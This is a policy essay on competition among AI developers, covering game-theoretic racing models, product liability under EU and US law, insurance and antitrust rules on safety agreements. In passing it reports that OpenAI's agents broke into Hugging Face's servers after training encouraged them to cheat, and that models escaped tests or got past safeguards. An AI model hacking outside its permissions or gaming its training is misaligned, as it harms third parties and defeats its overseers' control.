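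When an accident costs only 100, each company earns more by being fast, whatever its rival does. A earns 70 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 40 instead of 20 if B is fast. So both choose speed and earn 40 each, although they would each earn 50 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Amodei describes.

In this example, speed always brings in an extra 30, which equals the average loss from a 10% chance of losing 300. If an accident would cost more than 300, the companies do not need an agreement to be careful. So the critics and the AI companies may agree about how competition works but disagree about how much an accident would cost the company that caused it. Courts can raise that cost by making the company pay for more of the harm. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus shows that a company can also misjudge the cost, since the MAX crashes cost Boeing far more than simulator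 training would have.

Now suppose that an accident at one company also costs the other 100, perhaps because frightened customers stop using AI. A would lose 400 from its own accident, but B would lose only 100 from its own because it is beyond the reach of the courts. A chooses care and B chooses speed. B earns 70. A earns only 10, which is the 20 a careful company earns when its rival chooses speed, minus an average of 10 for B's accidents. Speeding up would not help A, because it would then earn nothing.

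This is the best case for coordination. If B became careful, A would gain 40 and B would lose 20, so A could compensate B and both would still be better off. But a government could also get B to choose care, without a deal between the companies, by fining B enough to raise the cost to B of its own accidents above 300.

### Uncertain risk and customers who pay for safety

The example assumes that both companies know the chance of an accident. In reality nobody does, and a company's choice depends heavily on its estimate. If speed adds a 5% chance of an accident instead of 10%, the loss from an accident has to exceed 600 before a selfish company does better by being careful. At 1%, it has to exceed 3,000. If the loss is 400, a selfish company that believes the 10% figure will be careful, while an equally selfish one that believes the 5% figure will be fast.

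The least worried company has the most reason to refuse to sign a promise to slow down, and Anthropic's experience suggests that tests may not change that company's mind. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that longer studies were still inconclusive. By the time one was finished, more powerful models were available.

Customers can make care more profitable. Suppose some of them prefer a safer product, so that a careful company with a fast rival earns 40 instead of 20, and the fast one earns 60 instead of 80. A company then earns only 10 more by moving fast, and care is more profitable once an accident costs more than 100. Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge safety well enough to choose this way. Independent tests would help customers judge it, and a company can submit its model to such tests without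 waiting for its competitors.

The example also leaves out what customers gain from speed. The two companies earn more if both are careful, but their customers may have to wait longer for better models. That delay would affect a business that would use those models to find software flaws or develop drugs.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would bind only those three companies. How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If three fast companies each have an independent 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 27%. If two of them slow down enough to eliminate their own risk, it falls to 10%, so an agreement that leaves out one developer can still prevent many accidents. But if the greatest danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful AI first, as in Armstrong's model, the two careful companies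 may just let the third one be first.

The careless company may be American. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. A US rule could bind xAI even if it didn't want to join an agreement. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and Mistral disputed its methods. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that open weights let customers build the safety controls they need. It also objected to a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

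An agreement to slow down would be harder to apply to open-weight models than to foreign ones. A developer that finds a fault in a model running on its own servers can withdraw the model or add a safeguard, but it can't do this with files that other people have already downloaded. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting when British and American government institutes tested it. An agreement would not affect the copies people already have, so developers would have to hold back their next models before release, as Moonshot partly did.

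Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American companies' models at hacking, so those companies had some time to spare. But Moonshot's score on its hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81% between its July and October models. If trailing developers improve at that rate, the leaders cannot wait long without losing their advantage.

Followers might also slow down if the leaders did, because they learn from the leaders' work. Nobody knows how much of Moonshot's progress depends on American research, so it is hard to estimate how much time an American-only slowdown would gain. Chinese export controls on hacking tools could restrain Moonshot and DeepSeek more directly, without requiring either company to make a deal with Anthropic.

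## Product liability for AI

A selfish company will be careful if an accident would cost it more than it gains by moving fast. David Sacks believes that product liability already makes accidents expensive enough to keep AI developers careful, and the Trump administration has taken a similar position. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Bessent had also refused to let the government act as a "liability shield" for AI companies.

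For product liability to work, people harmed by AI must be able to win in court, and the developer must be able to pay them.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack would give a lawyer plenty of evidence for such a case. Under strict liability, the claimant has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the company was.

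American courts generally recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a door plug without its bolts.
- A design defect affects every copy, as when Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger.

An AI model has no detailed design to depart from, so most claims about its behavior will concern design or warnings. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. This is fairly easy if the developer left out a monitor it used elsewhere, but much harder if the harm came from the training itself, because the claimant has no proven alternative training method to point to.

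### What the EU directive changes

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985, but it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) resolves this by classifying an AI system as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and its developer as the manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still govern earlier products, though a substantially modified product can count as new.

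A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior is still liable for any harm that behavior causes. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product acceptable. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a claimant could not rely only on Anthropic's improvements between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

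The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
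4. If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. AI developers may find this defense attractive, since their models sometimes behave in ways they didn't expect. But each published account of an incident adds to what a developer could have known, so after the summer of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a model breaking out of a test.

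The directive covers a narrower range of harm than its rules on evidence might suggest:

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective chatbot causes a medically recognized psychological injury | Yes |
| A defective agent destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the person can restore them at no cost |
| An agent loses a customer's money | No |
| A model invades someone's privacy or discriminates | Not for that alone |
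| A model breaks into a company's servers | No, because only people can claim, not companies |
| A hobbyist's free open-source model injures someone | Not from the hobbyist, but possibly from a company that built the model into its product |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. Victims can still use other laws, such as those on negligence and contracts, but without the directive's protections.

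So the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It also does not fit a model that a company uses only for research. It can apply to the first commercial use of an unreleased product inside the EU, but not to tests that a developer runs entirely in the United States.

A separate proposal from 2022 would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law in October 2026. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, an argument much like the one about Boeing's doors. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. Sam Altman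 has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, about how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

The directive addresses some of the companies' worries about their rivals. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative in Europe. A European company that builds a defective Chinese model into its own product is liable for the resulting harm. But someone who downloads an open-weight model directly from a foreign developer may have nobody in Europe to sue.

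Each member state also has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and Austria is late. Its consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People normally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older law until parliament acts.

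### American cases and bills

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In an important early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expression in it. This line is hard to draw because a chatbot's words result from its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

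Many more cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. That week Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three negligence suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

It is harder to prove that a product caused harm when a third person misused it. A woman is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defense that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. American courts sometimes find that a criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. The EU directive is stricter: a third person's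 act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, though the claimant still has to prove the defect.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits make AI companies more careful. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued it in August 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors later that year. Regulators and the press were also pressing the companies, so the changes cannot be attributed entirely to the lawsuits. But one would expect liability to lead to changes like these, since the victims were identifiable and the companies could fix the products without giving up their most valuable capabilities.

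OpenAI's pause in training is weaker evidence. Florida sued the company in June 2026 and in September asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But OpenAI had paused important training before Florida's request, after the Hugging Face attack.

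Congress has considered making such cases easier to win. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to help people sue developers for damages. None of these proposals has become law, but their chances may have improved since Democrats won control of Congress in November.

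### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasizes the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

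The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger. Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair practices law only if they have lost money or property, and the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization's diverted resources can count as such a loss.

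Such an order could prevent harm that no company could pay for afterward. It would also restrain five competitors at once without any agreement among them. But the judge would have to decide how dangerous future models are and what would make them safe enough, which would be difficult for a single court. The order also would not bind developers outside the case, such as DeepSeek.

The eight states are asking for a narrower order, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Nobody knows how to ensure this, so the order might amount to a ban on one company's work. Claims Journal quoted OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

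### Harm greater than a company can pay

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could not fully pay for, because even a court that makes no mistakes cannot collect more than the company owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $800 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The public should want the precaution, since it prevents an average of $5 billion of damage. But under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $100 billion. The precaution saves it an average of $500 million, which is less than the cost, so a selfish developer would not take it.

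Negligence works better in this example. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The company therefore avoids a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected saving of $1 billion, which covers the cost of the precaution. However, courts would have to know what reasonable care is, and even developers are not sure what it is for the most capable models.

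AI developers have money, but some of their leaders warn about disasters that would cost far more than any company is worth, and no one could sue if AI destroyed humanity.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than the government does, and it saves money because courts act only after somebody has been hurt. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to AI. Developers know their models best, but the harm from the largest accidents would exceed their assets, so the argument does not favor liability alone.

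AI firms might also escape lawsuits over smaller harms. If a model's bad advice costs a million people $20 each, few will hire a lawyer, although a class action can combine their claims. If hackers use AI to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model they used. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, the journalist Josh Marshall reluctantly agreed with Sacks that liability was a key issue. In his view, the technology industry has failed for 25 years to account properly for the harm it does to others.

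### Insurance, punitive damages and personal liability

The usual remedy for a company that cannot pay is compulsory insurance. In the example above, the precaution could save an insurer covering the full $1 trillion an average of $5 billion. The insurer could then offer a discount of more than $800 million, which would give the developer a reason to take the precaution. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer similarly charges safer plants less.

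Shavell's analysis also shows that insurance could make a company less careful if the insurer cannot tell whether the company is careful. The premium would be the same either way, and the company would no longer have its own assets at risk. AI insurers would need access to developers' tests and training records, and would have to judge risks that have little history. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

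No insurer is likely to sell $1 trillion of coverage either. Even with a shared industry fund, American nuclear operators are responsible for only about $16 billion per accident, and federal law limits their liability beyond that. The EU directive bars member states from capping what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but it does not require insurance. If the manufacturer is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a special fund, preferably without using public money.

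Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to charge companies for near misses. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack is the sort of case he had in mind. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For an accident that caused $1 million of harm, they would normally stay below $10 million, which is trivial to OpenAI. Legislation might allow more, though it would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

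Another option is to hold executives personally liable. Florida's suit names Altman as well as OpenAI, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Tech Justice Law lists a private case that does the same. Executives have even less money than their companies, so this does little for victims of a large accident, but it gives the person who makes the decision something to lose. Companies often weaken this effect by paying their executives' legal costs or buying insurance for them. Criminal penalties are harder to pass on to a company or insurer, but prosecutors won no convictions of individuals over the 737 MAX.

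### Liability alongside approval

Sacks objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability, which can happen. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims about its safety. That result followed from how Congress had written the law on medical devices, and Congress could write an AI law differently.

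Aircraft makers are subject to both regulatory approval and product liability. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FAA's approval of an engine did not automatically block a pilot's widow from suing over its design. Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process, and Constantin described Europe as having made that choice. But the EU also has the AI Act, so AI developers there will face safety rules as well as lawsuits.

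There are good reasons to have both regulatory approval and liability. Approval can stop a dangerous product before anyone is hurt, including one whose maker could never pay for the damage. Liability gives the maker a reason to look for faults that the regulator missed. Although the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, Boeing accepted in 2021 that it had to compensate the families of those who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages.

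## Antitrust law and safety agreements between AI developers

Liability applies to each AI developer separately, but a promise between developers raises an antitrust problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, these words would outlaw almost any business deal, so courts apply them only to agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. A violation also requires an agreement between at least two parties, so Anthropic would not break Section 1 by deciding on its own to stop work on a model, even if its customers badly wanted the model.

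### Agreements courts condemn and agreements they weigh

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", or automatically. If a court finds that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, they have broken the law even if they meant well or the agreement did some good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's reason from a 1984 case about televised college football: "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

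Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which works roughly as follows:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or leaving customers with worse products.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by letting them build something that neither could build alone.
3. The plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.
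4. If neither side has won by then, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

The second step is difficult for AI developers because the benefit has to be to competition. A lower chance of disaster is good for the public, but it does not obviously make the market more competitive.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their losses, so if an illegal agreement to slow development cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $300 million. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

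### A test method, an incident database and a promise to delay

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on a method for testing whether a model will break out of a sandbox, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The companies would have a good defense, because customers could compare the models more easily and each company could still decide what to do with its results. The agreement would be much riskier if it also limited how much testing each company could do, or if the companies designed the test to keep out a smaller competitor.

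The Supreme Court dealt with an abuse of this kind in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. When the association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The Court held that the steel pipe makers could be liable under antitrust law, even though the code concerned safety and the association's rules allowed them to recruit voters.

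A shared incident database would also fall under the rule of reason, and its legality would depend on what the companies put in it. An account of how a model got past a safeguard helps all developers prevent similar accidents. But competitors could use launch dates, planned prices or the test scores of unreleased models to judge how hard they need to compete. Singh notes on the competition-policy site ProMarket that the Justice Department thinks an exchange of information can be illegal even if it does not lead to price-fixing. The European Commission took a similar view of the German carmakers' talks about diesel exhaust. Developers could reduce the risk by having an independent body run the database and remove company names, as NASA does for airlines. They should also admit small developers, because a database open only to the leading companies could give them an unfair advantage.

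A promise to delay larger models carries the most antitrust risk of the three, since it looks like an agreement to produce less. In the football case, the Supreme Court weighed the colleges' agreement rather than condemning it automatically, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would find it hard to get the same treatment.

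The details would still affect the risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause that would start only when a model failed a test. Its developer would stop work on the model and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger had been investigated and reduced. Felstead compares several versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because nobody has made an agreement.
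- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- The companies sign a contract with one another. A court might condemn this automatically.

A pause works better if the companies make firm commitments, check one another's compliance and punish cheating, but each of these steps would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

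Companies might have a better defense if a short delay were a minor part of a larger project. For example, two developers jointly testing an unreleased model might agree not to release it until the tests ended. Courts sometimes weigh the benefits and harms of such a restriction when a legitimate joint project needs it. They would be less likely to do so if the delay were the whole purpose of the agreement.

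### The Professional Engineers case

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a safety argument much like Amodei's. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer was supposed to withdraw.

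The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that the rule protected the public. It said that if engineers competed on price, they would submit low bids and then spend too little time on the work. Clients would choose the cheapest engineer, and people might die in badly designed buildings. The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether any of this was likely. The society complained that he should have examined the evidence.

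The Supreme Court held that he did not have to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition. It may not ask whether competition itself is good, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and all eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal. In 2025, the Justice Department's Dina Kallay used this decision's sentence about competition producing "better goods and services" to explain antitrust law.

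The Court also rejected an exception for dangerous products. It pointed out that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft components, can hurt people if they are badly made. Exempting them all would practically repeal the act. But the Court said that an industry that thinks competition is unsuitable for it can ask Congress for an exemption.

### How far the case reaches an AI slowdown

The decision makes it hard for AI developers to defend an agreement in court by arguing that competition is making their products dangerous. The engineers restricted price bidding, while the developers would restrict the pace of development, but this difference matters little because antitrust law treats agreements that limit output just as harshly. Even if a court agreed to weigh a slowdown under the rule of reason, it might not treat greater safety as a benefit.

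Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. The second point does not distinguish the cases very well, since most people who use a bridge did not hire its engineer either. The possible scale of an AI disaster is a real difference, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people bad engineering might kill, and a trial judge would probably feel bound to follow that reasoning.

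In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court allowed that some ethical rules may promote competition, so the case does not outlaw every professional safety rule. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* therefore suggests that a professional body for AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. For courts to weigh this ban under the rule of reason, the body would need to show that the ban did not directly affect price or output and that it corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge whether an AI model is safe.

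The paper presents this argument as respectable but does not claim that it would win. The condition about output would be a serious obstacle. A rule requiring engineers to document their tests would probably meet it, but a rule stopping them from training larger models would directly reduce what their employers could sell.

The decision also does not prevent companies from asking for a law that slows them all down. American courts generally protect efforts to persuade the government, even when competitors act together and hope to profit from the result.

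### Lawful ways to cooperate

Developers already have several ways to work together without a new exemption. Miller notes that these give them different degrees of protection.

A standards body can write a common test method. Since 2004, if a standards body notifies the government of its work, courts must judge that work under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses from it instead of triple damages. This protection does not cover the companies that take part, so a company that manipulates the process, as the steel makers did, can still face triple damages.

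The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives similar protection to companies that research or test something together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, but that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. The act could therefore cover joint research on training a model to stay within its permissions, but not a joint decision to stop training models until somebody has found out how to do this. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow output restrictions for specific dangers, with a time limit and a review.

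A formal venture is also too slow for some problems. If a researcher at OpenAI finds a flaw that probably affects Google's models too, the useful response is to call Google that day. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers often cannot approve such calls because the law is too unclear.

Companies with a definite plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Singh recommends this for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so they could fix flaws in important software. Google took part, while many of its smaller competitors had to wait. In a review, the department could check that the members used the model only for security and that the restriction on access lasted no longer than necessary.

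Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. But the department answered quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment, and it could presumably do the same for AI. A more fundamental weakness is that a letter does not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Nor does it fully bind the department, though companies that follow a letter are much less likely to face a federal case.

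Congress has gone further for threats to computer security. Some companies had avoided warning competitors about attacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to such warnings. Companies remained nervous, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly exempted sharing information about cyber threats. Technical details of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers would fit this exemption fairly well. An explanation of how training had encouraged the agents to cheat might not, although it could be more useful to other developers.

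### The Frontier Model Forum

The main industry body for this work is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and that in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information. Few details of how the sharing works are public. The Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups.

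The forum's caution is some of the best evidence that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. According to Just Security, Meserole said antitrust concerns had made members conservative about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

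AI developers' fear of antitrust law does not prove that the law forbids them from cooperating on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. But they used only models already public, and Felstead suspects they may have been worried about how regulators would react if they went further.

The government added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) quotes the agencies' explanation that the guidelines did not address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence". Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines. A former general counsel of the FTC welcomed the inquiry in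 comments published by the Mercatus Center. Several organizations, including RAND, asked for guidance on AI.

### The attempt to write an exemption in 2026

Members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei published his September essay. In June, Republican Representative Bob Latta offered one in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed adding similar language to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill.

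Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill on July 23, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its main terms are:

- Companies could exchange information and help about six kinds of risk. These include the theft of AI by hostile countries, its use to make weapons, a loss of human control over it, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harm.
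- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce these risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.
- A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce such a risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the risks worse overall.

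The amendment to the defense bill protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The separate bill more clearly protects the agreement to delay. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) called the exemption "narrowly tailored" and emphasized threats from China. "Narrowly tailored" describes the information-sharing provision better than the delay provision, which could cover almost any stage of a model's development.

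Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, was unimpressed when Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. Godoy reported his comment on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had described competition among developers as healthy and pointed to their almost weekly model releases. A joint slowdown would reduce the activity he was praising. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", Law360 reported.

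The companies did not present a united case either. Several developers, including OpenAI, had complained for years that antitrust law discouraged cooperation, but Altman had said that OpenAI's safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. These positions are compatible, since most of what OpenAI could have done to prevent the Hugging Face attack required no help from a competitor.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

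On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to AP, they allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They also cite the July petition as an early sign of coordination, and argue that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable.

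The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit's main difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and praising a rival's essay is not a promise to follow it. Amodei's request for permission suggests he did not think the companies had a deal yet. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, but Anthropic released a stronger model in November, and OpenAI had its own reason to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

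Private messages between the companies could change this assessment. Public statements alone can also be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, even though it did not allege that the rival had accepted. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was discussing public safety rather than prices and wanted governments involved, but an antitrust lawyer would still advise caution.

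### The case for an exemption

The strongest argument for an exemption is that even a careful company cannot remove some dangers alone. Just Security gives the example of several American developers with equally capable models. If one restricts access to stop Chinese developers from copying its model, those developers can copy a competitor's instead. Restricting access works only if all the American developers do it, but an agreement to do so might look like an illegal limit on output.

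Meserole estimated that foreign developers used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones, and that distillation had helped cut the gap to four to six months. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If American companies could delay such copying, hospitals and software makers would have more time to fix flaws before powerful hacking tools became freely available.

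An exemption could also help the government test models. A recent executive order asks companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. A company willing to allow 90 days might lose customers to competitors that allowed only 30. With an exemption, companies could agree on 90 days.

Supporters also argue that agency guidance would not be enough, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state courts. The subscribers sued within a week of a public discussion, which makes the companies' fear of litigation more credible. The cybersecurity law is an encouraging precedent, since Congress passed it after agency guidance had failed to reassure companies. However, Just Security is not a neutral source on the new bill, because the writers had drafted a similar proposal at the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors.

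### The case against an exemption

An antitrust exemption would let the companies with the most to gain from a slowdown decide its terms. The leading companies could keep their market positions while spending less to compete, and the public would have to trust that safety was their real reason for slowing down. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

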